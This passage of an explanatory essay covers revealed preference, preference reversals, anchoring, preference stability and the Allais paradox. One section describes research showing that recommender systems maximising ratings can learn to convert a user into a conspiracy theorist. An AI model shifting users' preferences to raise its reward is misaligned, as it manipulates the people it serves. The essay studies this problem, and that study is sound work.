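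Sen also argued, in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), that the list of options can itself affect a sensible choice. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered him tea or cocaine. Adding an option he doesn't want would change his choice between tea and going home, an apparent breach of context-independence. Like Erna, who declined the last apple in the basket, he would not be contradicting himself, because he would have learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. Sen concludes that nobody can tell from two choices alone whether they conflict, without knowing what the chooser was trying to do.

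### Preference as choice by definition

Some economists reply that these objections concern a different subject. In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that when economists say someone prefers A to B, they mean only that she would choose A over B. A utility function then compactly describes her choices and makes no claim about her feelings or her brain, so psychologists can refute it only by showing that she chooses differently, not that she feels or reasons differently.

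Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same definition to welfare. On their account, when economists call a change an improvement for somebody, they mean that she would choose it. Welfare in this sense helps to explain which institutions last, since people will try to replace an arrangement if they would all choose another. Gul and Pesendorfer deny that economists also have the task of making people happier or correcting their goals, which they compare to therapy.

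On this definition the vegetarian does prefer Parmesan, and an economist who says so is right. He can predict what she will buy next week, and that she will stop if somebody tells her about the rennet. The reply therefore successfully defends using revealed preference for forecasting, but it gives up the inference that Sen and Hausman were attacking. If "she prefers Parmesan" means only that she buys it, it is no reason to send her some. An adviser who wants to infer what would be good for her from her purchases must also assume that she buys what she wants and knows what she is buying, and her efficiency score of 1 does not support that assumption.

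The definition also requires a person's choices to form a single pattern. The fruit buyer's two purchases do not form one, and neither do the choices of people who pick one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

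## Two bets ranked in opposite orders: whether preferences exist before they are elicited

A gambler can play one of two bets on a wheel with 36 equally likely numbers. The P bet, named for its high probability of winning, pays $4 on 35 of the numbers and loses $1 on the other. The $ bet pays $16 on 11 of the numbers and loses $1.50 on the remaining 25. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost identical:

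P bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86

$ bet: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

A sensible person could prefer either bet, depending on how she feels about risk, but the one she prefers should also be worth more to her. Yet many people who choose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet, which psychologists call a preference reversal. The fruit buyer's tastes might have changed from one week to the next, but people can contradict themselves about the same two bets within an hour, when only the question has changed.

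### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted the effect from their earlier work, where they had noticed that people attend most to the probabilities when choosing between bets and to the amounts of money when pricing them. To test the prediction, they built pairs of bets like the one above, asked students to choose from each pair, and later asked them to price each bet separately.

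| Experiment | Students | Price asked for | Priced the $ bet higher after choosing the P bet | Priced the P bet higher after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 73 per cent of the students reversed every time they chose a P bet. They rated their preferences as no weaker when they reversed than when they were consistent, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

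The reversals persisted in the third experiment, which was designed to rule out carelessness. Each student worked alone with the experimenter, went through every pair three times, and heard his earlier answers before giving a final one. He then priced the bets in the same way. A spin of a roulette wheel produced an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise he played it. This rule gave students a reason to price truthfully, because someone who values a bet at $4 but asks for $5 will miss an offer of $4.50.

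Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. The P bet's $4 needs little adjustment, but the $ bet's $16 needs a lot, and people stop too soon. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The 49 pairs in the second experiment support this account. The larger the $ bet's possible loss compared with the P bet's, the more students chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on the prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with the prices (0.55) but not with the choices (−0.03). When challenged about a price, one student admitted that he had been looking at the points and not thinking about the odds.

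The psychologists later repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals, including for bets that lose money on average.

### Two attempts to find the cause

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe it. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible explanations, most of which would have left economic theory intact. For example, the students might have had too little money at stake, asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining, or given odd answers because they expected psychologists to deceive them.

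Grether and Plott recruited students from economics and political science classes and paid one group a flat fee. For the other group, they picked one of each student's decisions at random and carried it out for real money. After choosing a P bet, students with the flat fee reversed 56 per cent of the time, and students with money at stake 70 per cent. Reversals in the opposite direction stayed below 15 per cent in both groups. The effect persisted in a further experiment that avoided the language of selling. Grether and Plott conceded that the results seemed to rule out optimisation of any kind behind even very simple choices, but they did not propose giving up the theory. Plott later explained in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that economists keep it, although direct tests can reject it, because no alternative accomplishes as much.

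A reversal could still mean either that people's choices run in a cycle, like the stamp collector's, or that their prices disagree with their choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by adding a sum of money to each pair of bets as a third option. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. She then chooses between $4 in cash and each of the bets. If her choices match her prices, she will take the $ bet over the cash, and the cash over the P bet. Since she also takes the P bet over the $ bet, her choices form a cycle. If instead she takes the cash over both bets, her choices do not form a cycle, and she priced the $ bet too high.

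Only 10 per cent of the reversals were cycles. People had overpriced the $ bet in 65.5 per cent, underpriced the P bet in 6.1 per cent, and done both in 18.4 per cent. Tversky and his colleagues also addressed the objection that selling a bet to a random offer encourages truthful prices only if the seller obeys expected utility theory. They used the prices only to rank the bets, and let people play whichever bet they had priced higher.

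"Overpriced" here means priced above what the person's choices imply, so overpricing does not establish that choices reveal what people want and prices distort it. The choices are consistent with one another in these cases, which counts in their favour, but choosing, like pricing, can lead people to focus on some features of a bet over others. An economist who thought that people neglect the size of the prize when they choose could read the same figures as evidence that they undervalue the $ bet.

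### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

If how a question is asked can change the way people rank two bets, some people may have had no ranking before anyone asked. On this view, people construct their preferences while being questioned, from whatever the question brings to mind. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast this view with economists' usual assumption that preferences already exist. They say most researchers take a position in between, that people construct their preferences when a situation is new to them.

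The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed during elicitation comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A chance device could make any of these answers binding, so the students had a reason to take them seriously. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

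Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and most valued the better wine above the ordinary one. They could rank similar items without knowing what any of them was worth. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, settles on one for an irrelevant reason, and then keeps later answers consistent with it. For example, someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle can hardly offer $20 for a rare one.

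They tested this with an unpleasant noise, so that people could sample what they were pricing. Ninety students first said whether they would listen to five minutes of it for a sum taken from their social security number, and then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers for $3.55. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. Students also asked for less for the ten-minute noise when they priced it first ($5.16) than when they priced it after the shorter ones ($7.15).

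When the same students ranked the five-minute noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the number had no detectable effect on where they put it. This counts against the view that people construct all their preferences on the spot. The students seem to have already had some idea of how bad the noise was, but no way of turning it into dollars. But a later paper by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reports cases in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

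Orderly answers of this kind would do well on the consistency tests that economists apply to shoppers. A shopper who remembered all her past choices and avoided contradicting them could get a perfect score, even if a random number had determined her first choice.

Researchers dispute how much random numbers move prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found only a very weak effect on prices for ordinary goods, and none on prices for simple lotteries. Another team reported that it could not replicate the noise experiments, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original. The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results from experiments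 in which people compared something with a number before making a judgement. The overall effect is large (0.825 standard deviations between judgements made after high and low numbers) and remains after a correction for unpublished failures. It shrinks, possibly to nothing, when the number is obviously random or when people have money at stake. The keyboard experiment had both features, so its threefold gap is probably a poor guide to how much prices usually move. The evidence for reversals between bets is stronger, since they don't need a random number and Grether and Plott found more of them with money at stake.

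### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott came to think that such experiments test people too early. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) set out the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. People facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively at first. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, they settle into a pattern of choices that the standard theory describes well. Later, they learn to take into account that other people are making sensible choices too. On this view, reversals are early mistakes that should fade with experience, much as friction decreases when a surface is polished.

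In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky had similarly suggested that people would normally correct their departures from the older theory if they could. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman nevertheless rejected Plott's version of the argument.

Some evidence supports Plott. In 1996 James Cox and Grether had people price the bets in auctions, over several rounds and for real money, and reversals became less common. But *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) distinguishes learning how an institution works from learning about one's own values. A student who stops asking $9 for the $ bet may have learned how auctions penalize high prices without learning anything about her taste for risk. If she trades at $9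 and plays often enough, she will also notice that the bet returns less than $4 on average. The P bet has the same average return, so she can correct her prices from this experience without learning which bet she would rather play.

Bidders can also copy one another. Ariely and colleagues held small auctions in which people bid the payment they would accept to listen to an unpleasant noise. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of ten cents, and others a payment of a dollar. Over nine rounds the bids within each group drew closer together, as Plott would expect. But they settled at different levels, with an average payment of 59 cents in the one-dollar groups and 8 cents in the ten-cent groups.

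The experiment shows that convergence by itself is weak evidence for Plott. An economist who watched only one group would have seen disagreement fade with experience, and might well have concluded that the bidders were discovering what the noise was worth to them. To support that conclusion, she would need groups with different starting points to end up at the same price. The result doesn't refute Plott, because the experiment had only fifty-three students in eight small markets and ran for only nine rounds.

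### Stable rankings reported badly

Perhaps people do have a ranking and simply make mistakes when they report it. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this in 1971. Let p be the share of cases in which people truly rank the P bet first, and suppose that they report the wrong order at a rate r. The share of cases in which they report the P bet first is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2r)

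The error rate r may be higher for prices than for choices. But as long as people are right more often than wrong, mistakes move the reported share towards a half and never past it. If most people truly ranked the P bet first, they would mostly choose it and mostly price it higher. In the three experiments, students chose the P bet 51, 53 and 57 per cent of the time, but priced it higher only 12, 39 and 30 per cent of the time. Because 51 per cent is so close to a half, almost random choosing could nearly account for the first experiment. But that would be strange, since the students mostly rated their preferences as strong.

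This argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. Pricing mistakes may favour the $ bet, because someone who is confused could price that bet as high as $16, while nobody who understands the P bet will ask for more than $4. Collins and James (2015) conclude that noisy choice and the form of the question together cause reversals, which seems more plausible than either explanation alone.

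A similar dispute concerns choices with no prices in them. In 1969 Tversky offered students five bets. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5. Each later bet raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11/24 chance of $4. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so that neighbouring bets looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours, and the better chance when they compared the first bet with the last. He picked eight students who had shown some tendency towards this pattern and gave them every pair twenty times. The majority choices of six of them formed a cycle.

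Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if his preferences never do. A man's mood might vary between three equally common states. From best to worst, he ranks three bets A, B, C in the first state, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Each ranking is transitive, yet he would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

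Transitivity still limits such patterns. No single ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of the three can hold at any moment. The three proportions therefore cannot add up to more than 2. The moody man's add up to exactly 2. If each had been 80 per cent, the total would have been 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced them. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than twenty other studies, and found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitive preferences was compatible with transitive ones. Michael Birnbaum replied that proportions discard useful information about which choices a person made on the same occasion. Two people with the same proportions may differ in whether they ever chose A over B, B over C and C over A in one sitting.

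The reanalysis weakens the case that people's preferences are intransitive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems for a stable ranking hidden by noise. The moody man's preferences are transitive at every moment, yet he has no single order of A, B and C for a model to recover. Even an analyst who knew everything about him could report only how often he held each order.

### What careful questioning approaches

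Polishing a plane brings the block's acceleration closer to g sin θ, and the limit is the same whoever does the polishing. An interviewer can similarly remove distractions, raise the stakes and give people time to think. Lichtenstein and Slovic did all three in their third experiment, and in more than half of the cases where students chose the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet. Careful choosing and careful pricing led these students towards opposite orders. If two ways of polishing a plane led to different accelerations, a physicist would suspect that they were doing something besides removing friction.

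The experimenters also interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and explained the contradiction to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the experimenter described a money pump. In one interview recorded by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen the P bet three times but gave final prices of 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet. If he would also buy at those prices, an experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. The other two students kept their answers even after hearing this argument, insisting that the answers reflected how they felt.

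A student who gives way can make their preferences consistent by choosing the $ bet or by lowering its price, and the money pump argument supports both changes equally. The nine who changed their minds may have realised what they had wanted all along, or they may have formed a preference on the spot, under pressure from an experimenter who grew more insistent the longer they resisted.

A single ranking can still be a good model in some cases. Almost every business student ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever number they started from, and the listeners wanted more money for longer noises in every condition. A modeller can test whether a comparison is this robust by asking about it in several ways and from several starting points. If the answers agree, she has some reason to treat the ranking as one the person already had before she asked. With the two bets the answers disagree,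 and measuring the choices or the prices more precisely would not tell her which bet to give to someone who can have only one.

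## The same person years later: the assumption of stable preferences

The students who ranked two bets in opposite orders did so within an hour. If they had given those answers ten years apart, they might not have contradicted themselves. A man who loved loud parties at twenty and avoids them at thirty may have been right about himself both times, yet many models give him a single utility function for life.

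Economists have two practical reasons for this idealisation. If the fruit buyer's tastes may change every week, any record of her purchases fits some sequence of tastes, so no purchase can count against a theory about her. The second reason is a measurement problem, which Meier and Sprenger (2015) describe in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*. When a household borrows more this year than last, an economist who assumes that tastes are fixed can look for a change in interest rates or income. If tastes may also have changed, the borrowing alone won't show how much each cause contributed.

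### A growing love of music

The boldest defence of fixed tastes is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). (Becker is the economist who imagined shoppers choosing at random.) The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that an argument must stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead mean that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", so we have no more reason to dispute them than to dispute the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they want economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it.

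Music looks like a counterexample. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that people don't ultimately want concerts or recordings. They want something they produce for themselves out of time and skill, in this case the appreciation of music:

M = f(t, S)

M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and S is "music capital", the listener's stock of experience and training. Past listening adds to S, and a larger S makes each hour of listening more productive. The listener's utility function, which ranks combinations of M and everything else, never changes, but the "shadow price" of M does. This price is roughly the value of the time it takes to produce one more unit of M, minus a saving because listening now makes later listening more productive.

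Suppose that M is simply t × S, that an hour of a woman's time is worth $20, and that her music capital triples over several years from 1 to 3. Leaving the saving aside, the price of a unit of appreciation falls from $20 to $6.67. If she responds strongly to the lower price and wants nine times as much appreciation, she goes from two units a week to 18, and from two hours of listening to six. Her friends say that she has acquired a taste for music. Stigler and Becker would say that she always had the taste and has become better at satisfying it. If she responds weakly and wants only 1.7 times as much, her listening falls from two hours a week to a little over one.

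Heroin has the opposite effect in their theory. Each use reduces the euphoria from the next dose, so the price of euphoria rises. A user who is very unwilling to go without euphoria will buy more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria, again with no change in his tastes.

### Explaining a change or renaming it

Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily in 2001, objected that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes in taste by definition. If a man liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year, an economist can always explain the switch by saying he has acquired "vanilla capital". This freedom could leave the theory with no predictions, as could splitting outcomes to remove an inconsistency.

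The theory does make some predictions, however. Stigler and Becker expect a tax to reduce heavy users' consumption only slightly for habits of the heroin kind, but a good deal for habits of the musical kind. They also expect a permanent change in people's surroundings to change young people's habits more than old people's, because the old have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. An economist could also test the listener's musical skill. If her listening tripled while her skill, her income and the cost of her time stayed the same, music capital would not explain the increase.

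Stigler and Becker name one observation that might contradict their hypothesis, which is behaviour that stays the same while prices and incomes change. But they attribute much of this behaviour to habit, which saves people the cost of gathering information. Only a habit that outlasted a large and permanent change would be hard for them to explain. They also admit that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, a difference that most people put down to taste. They call their hypothesis both "trivial", because it only tells economists to apply their usual reasoning as widely as possible, and a demanding challenge. It is reasonable as advice to researchers but much weaker as a claim about what people are like.

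Whether the listener's taste grew or her skill did may not matter for forecasting ticket sales, but it matters a great deal for judging what is good for someone. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody had stopped him. This follows if he has one lasting set of preferences and has weighed everything by it. But if the drug changed what he wants, his preferences when he took the first dose may conflict with his preferences once he can't stop, and the theory offers no way to decide between them.

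### What repeated measurements show

Psychologists and economists have asked many people the same questions years apart. The largest study of attitudes to risk is Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combines data from 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Some of the measures are questions about how willing people are to take risks. Others are questions about how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking, and the rest are choices between gambles.

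Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability is also the correlation to expect if people answered the same question twice in quick succession. It was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for frequency and only 0.25 for gambles. Frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks, though stable smoking habits may reflect nicotine addiction more than a taste for risk. The correlations fell as the time between measurements increased, most visibly for stated willingness and frequency. Stated willingness was most stable in middle age.

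The correlations between different measures were also weak, averaging 0.17 across all pairs and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. An analyst who assumes that a client has a fixed attitude to risk therefore has to specify which attitude.

The results for patience are similar. Meier and Sprenger offered clients of a free tax-preparation centre in Boston 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid some of them according to one of their choices. Among the 203 people who gave orderly answers in both 2007 and 2008, the correlation between the two years was about 0.5. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose answers would change. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (2024) covers 39 samples and reports a typical correlation of 0.67 for such tasks, with the highest correlations when the second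 test comes within a month.

A correlation of 0.5 or 0.7 might mean that people change a lot in a year or that the questions measure them badly. *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) separates the two with a Dutch survey that put the same statements to people every year. Real changes add up, so they should lower the correlation further with each passing year. Random error lowers it at the first repetition but no further after that. For aversion to financial risk, the raw correlation after one year was 0.70. If real change explained the whole shortfall, the correlation would drop to 0.17 after five years. After correcting for error, Salamanca estimates the one-year correlation at 0.966, which implies 0.84 after five years. The corrected figure for patience is 0.985, and he finds that both attitudes change little over a decade or more.

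The table applies his figures for risk aversion to three gaps. It also gives the chance that two people picked at random will still be in the same order, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve.

| Time between measurements | Correlation of underlying attitudes | Chance of the same order | Correlation of survey scores | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.00 | 99% | 0.70 | 75% |
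| One year | 0.97 | 92% | 0.68 | 74% |
| Ten years | 0.71 | 75% | 0.50 | 67% |

Over a week, assuming that Anna's attitude to risk is fixed causes almost no error, and nearly all the error comes from measuring it badly. With gambles, whose reliability is 0.25, two people would be ranked in the same order on an immediate repetition only about 58 per cent of the time. Over ten years, the assumption becomes a serious source of error. If Anna is more cautious than Ben today, there is a one-in-four chance that she won't be in ten years' time, even if the survey were perfect.

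These corrected figures may make preferences look slightly more stable than they are. If someone misreads a statement in the same way every year, Salamanca's method counts the misreading as part of their stable attitude. Correlations also show only whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so they would not fall if everyone became more patient by the same amount. In *Long Term Stability of Time Preferences*, Hardardottir (2016) also analysed Dutch survey answers, from 1998 to 2012, and found that individuals were relatively stable while the overall level of patience clearly was not.

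Attitudes may also swing from day to day around a steady average. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) surveyed 2,266 Dutch people during March and December 2020, with different people answering on different days. The typical results for the two months were almost the same, but people were more cautious and more patient on days when Covid hospital admissions were rising faster. A large increase in the growth rate of admissions went with a fall in the median discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future money, from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent. Simpler questions showed no such movement, and only 246 people took part in both months. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much any one person's preferences move, but it is still a reason not to base a long-term plan on answers given on a single day in a crisis.

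Major life events seem to change people's attitudes less than one might expect. *Intra-individual stability of two survey measures on forward-looking attitude* (Preuss, 2021) compared many such events with changes in how much Dutch and German people thought about the future, and found little or no connection. But all these studies measure very general attitudes. A woman may be as patient at forty as she was at twenty but no longer want the career, city or husband she wanted then.

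### The would-be poet

A choice of career can change the preferences by which a person will later judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he has never pursued it. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life. Suppose that he now has an office job and that an adviser could talk him into leaving it. He might rate a year of each life like this:

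| | A year as a poet | A year in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Derek now, and later if he stays in the office | 10 | 4 |
| Derek after he becomes a poet | 2 | 6 |

If his present preferences decide the matter, Derek should choose poetry, which he now rates at 10, over office work, which he rates at 4. This choice respects his ambition, but a later Derek who had no say in it would have a long and disagreeable life. If each year counts as he will rate it when he lives it, he should stay in the office, because he will rate his years there at 4 and would rate his years as a poet at 2. But he would spend those office years wishing he were a poet.

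The adviser might instead ask which choice Derek will approve of later. Neither choice passes this test, because whether he becomes a poet or a clerk, he would rather be the other. In other cases both choices may pass. A woman may be equally glad of her choice whether or not she has a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this difficulty in 2019 for policies that aim to make people better off as judged by themselves, because a policy can change what those people prefer.

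In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If Derek's present self has weight w and his later self has weight 1 − w, a poet's life scores 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w, and the office scores 4. He should become a poet if w is more than a quarter. This method gives a clear answer once somebody has chosen w, but people who think they owe more to their future selves than to their present ambitions will choose a smaller w than others would.

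The average also requires both Dereks to use the same scale, and their choices can't show whether they do. Suppose we add 3 to both of the poet's ratings, making them 5 and 9. He still prefers the office by the same margin and would make the same choices, even between gambles. But the poet's life now scores 5 + 5w, which beats the office whatever the weight. Anyone who uses Pettigrew's method therefore needs another way to compare how much the two Dereks care.

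Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on the table by arguing that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. If being a poet is like that, Derek can't fill in the second row by imagining what it would be like. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Derek can ask himself this, but an adviser who answers for him is deciding what sort of person he will be.

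### When changing the person pays

A computer system that deals with people every day may change what they want, and a designer who assumes that their preferences are fixed can end up rewarding the system for changing them. This differs from a physicist's assumption that a pendulum's length is constant, which has no effect on the pendulum.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose recommendation system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown one at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. His designers assume he has one fixed set of preferences and train the system to maximise the total rating. But each rating reflects Bob's preferences at that moment. If doing nothing counts as zero, three recommendations total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and thirty total 2,800. The highest-scoring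 policy is to convert him and keep him converted, though nobody asked for that and it requires no intent to manipulate anyone. Systems that learn by trial and error which recommendations get the most clicks have much the same problem, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which one irreversible step changes a person. If the person's long-run average ratings can be higher after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will take that step. Planning less far ahead can remove this incentive, but it can create another. For example, a system that considers only immediate clicks will keep using clickbait headlines even though they later lose readers' trust.

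Adding up different ratings might solve this. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. The first, which adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, is the one that rewards converting him, and the other seven fail in other ways.

| Criterion | Whose ratings count | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The person's at the end | The converted Bob approves, so converting him pays even with a single recommendation |
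| Initial | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later wants to stop |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the system pushes him into a life he will dislike |
| Constrained | His at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | It rules out changes that a good teacher or therapist would bring about, and often leaves only inaction |
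| Myopic | His at the present step, with no regard to later ones | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers declare correct | The designers have to choose the set, and satisfying Derek's ambition still produces a Derek who hates the result |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every self he could become | A single objecting self is enough to block an action |

The initial criterion can lead a system to change a person's preferences, even though the system seems to have nothing to gain from changing them if it goes on using the old ones. The life that Derek's present self rates highest is the one that will change him, so a system that follows his present ratings will change him in satisfying them.

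The last criterion allows an action only if every possible self likes it at least as much as inaction. This protects Bob from conversion, since his present self objects. But it also gives a veto to the conspiracy theorist he might become, even if he never becomes one. If the present Bob asked for articles that debunk conspiracies, his request could be refused just because that possible self would object.

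A formula alone seems unlikely to settle the matter, because the numbers don't show which changes are improvements. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with string quartets and kept every rating the same, Bob would start by hating quartets and end by loving them, and many people would praise the system as a good music teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a new story can reverse our judgement of an influence without altering the mathematics. Stigler and Becker's theory doesn't help either, because it treats advertising as a source of knowledge, "real or fancied", that makes an unchanging taste easier to satisfy. That description fits both a man who has learned to appreciate quartets and one who has been fooled.

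These examples are deliberately simple. Each proves that a criterion can fail, but none shows how often real systems change people for the worse, and a criterion that fails for Bob may work well in a narrower setting. On the other hand, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already has every possible Bob's ratings of everything. A real system would have to infer those ratings from what he does, so it could also fail by getting them wrong.

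*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, rather than to satisfy preferences. Such standards could forbid converting Bob, even if he would be grateful afterwards. But they would still have to specify how hard an assistant may press Derek to write, and people who disagree about what a good friend would do for him will disagree about that too.

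## The Allais choices: rationality as description and as standard

Derek's preferences conflict because life as a poet would change him. But many people give conflicting answers to two questions asked a minute apart, though they haven't changed in between. The French economist Maurice Allais published the questions in 1953 as a challenge to expected utility theory. People answer both of Allais's questions by making a choice, whereas the students in the betting experiments chose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

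In the first question, option A pays 100 million francs for certain. Option B gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second question, option C gives an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and option D gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Otherwise, they pay nothing. Allais expected people to choose A, because it guarantees a fortune, and D, because its prize is five times as large and the chances of winning are almost the same.

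No utility function fits both choices. Let u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of the two prizes, and set the utility of winning nothing at zero, which we may do because the zero point is arbitrary. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), and therefore 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500)

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100)

The first choice implies that 500 million is worth less to her than 1.1 times what 100 million is worth, and the second implies that it is worth more. Assuming she is greedier or more cautious doesn't remove the contradiction, because any change in her utilities affects both choices in the same way. Her answers violate the independence axiom, which states that a part two gambles have in common should not affect which of them a person prefers. A and B share an 89 per cent chance of 100 million, C and D share an 89 per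 cent chance of nothing, and without these shared parts the two choices are identical.

### How often people choose A and D

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the effect is fragile. An earlier version of the data, with two more experiments, contains 9,152 pairs of answers. When the money was imaginary, about 31 per cent of people chose A and D, and 10 per cent chose B and C, which also violates the axiom. When the money was real, 16 per cent chose A and D, and 20 per cent chose B and C. Most people in both groups made choices consistent with the axiom.

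People's choices depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In one study that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 44 per cent of people chose A and D from the usual descriptions, but only 11 per cent did so when the experimenter described the same chances in stages. The opposite pattern is common when the risky option divides its extra probability equally between the best and worst results, instead of ten to one as in Allais's version.

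Experiments with real money had almost always used small sums, whereas Allais's 100 million francs would be worth about $3.25 million today. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested larger stakes on students in Nairobi. The top prize was about $4 for some students and about $400, several months' income, for others. Each student answered only one of the questions. With the small prizes, 15 per cent took the safer option in the first question and 5 per cent in the second. With the large prizes, 56 per cent did so in the first and 32 per cent in the second. Expected utility theory implies that the two percentages should be equal, but the gap was 10 percentage points with the small prizes and 24 with the large ones. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the students had much more reason to think when the prizes were large.

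### Better descriptions

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes expected utility theory in two main ways. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and losses count for more than equal gains. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and make certain outcomes especially attractive.

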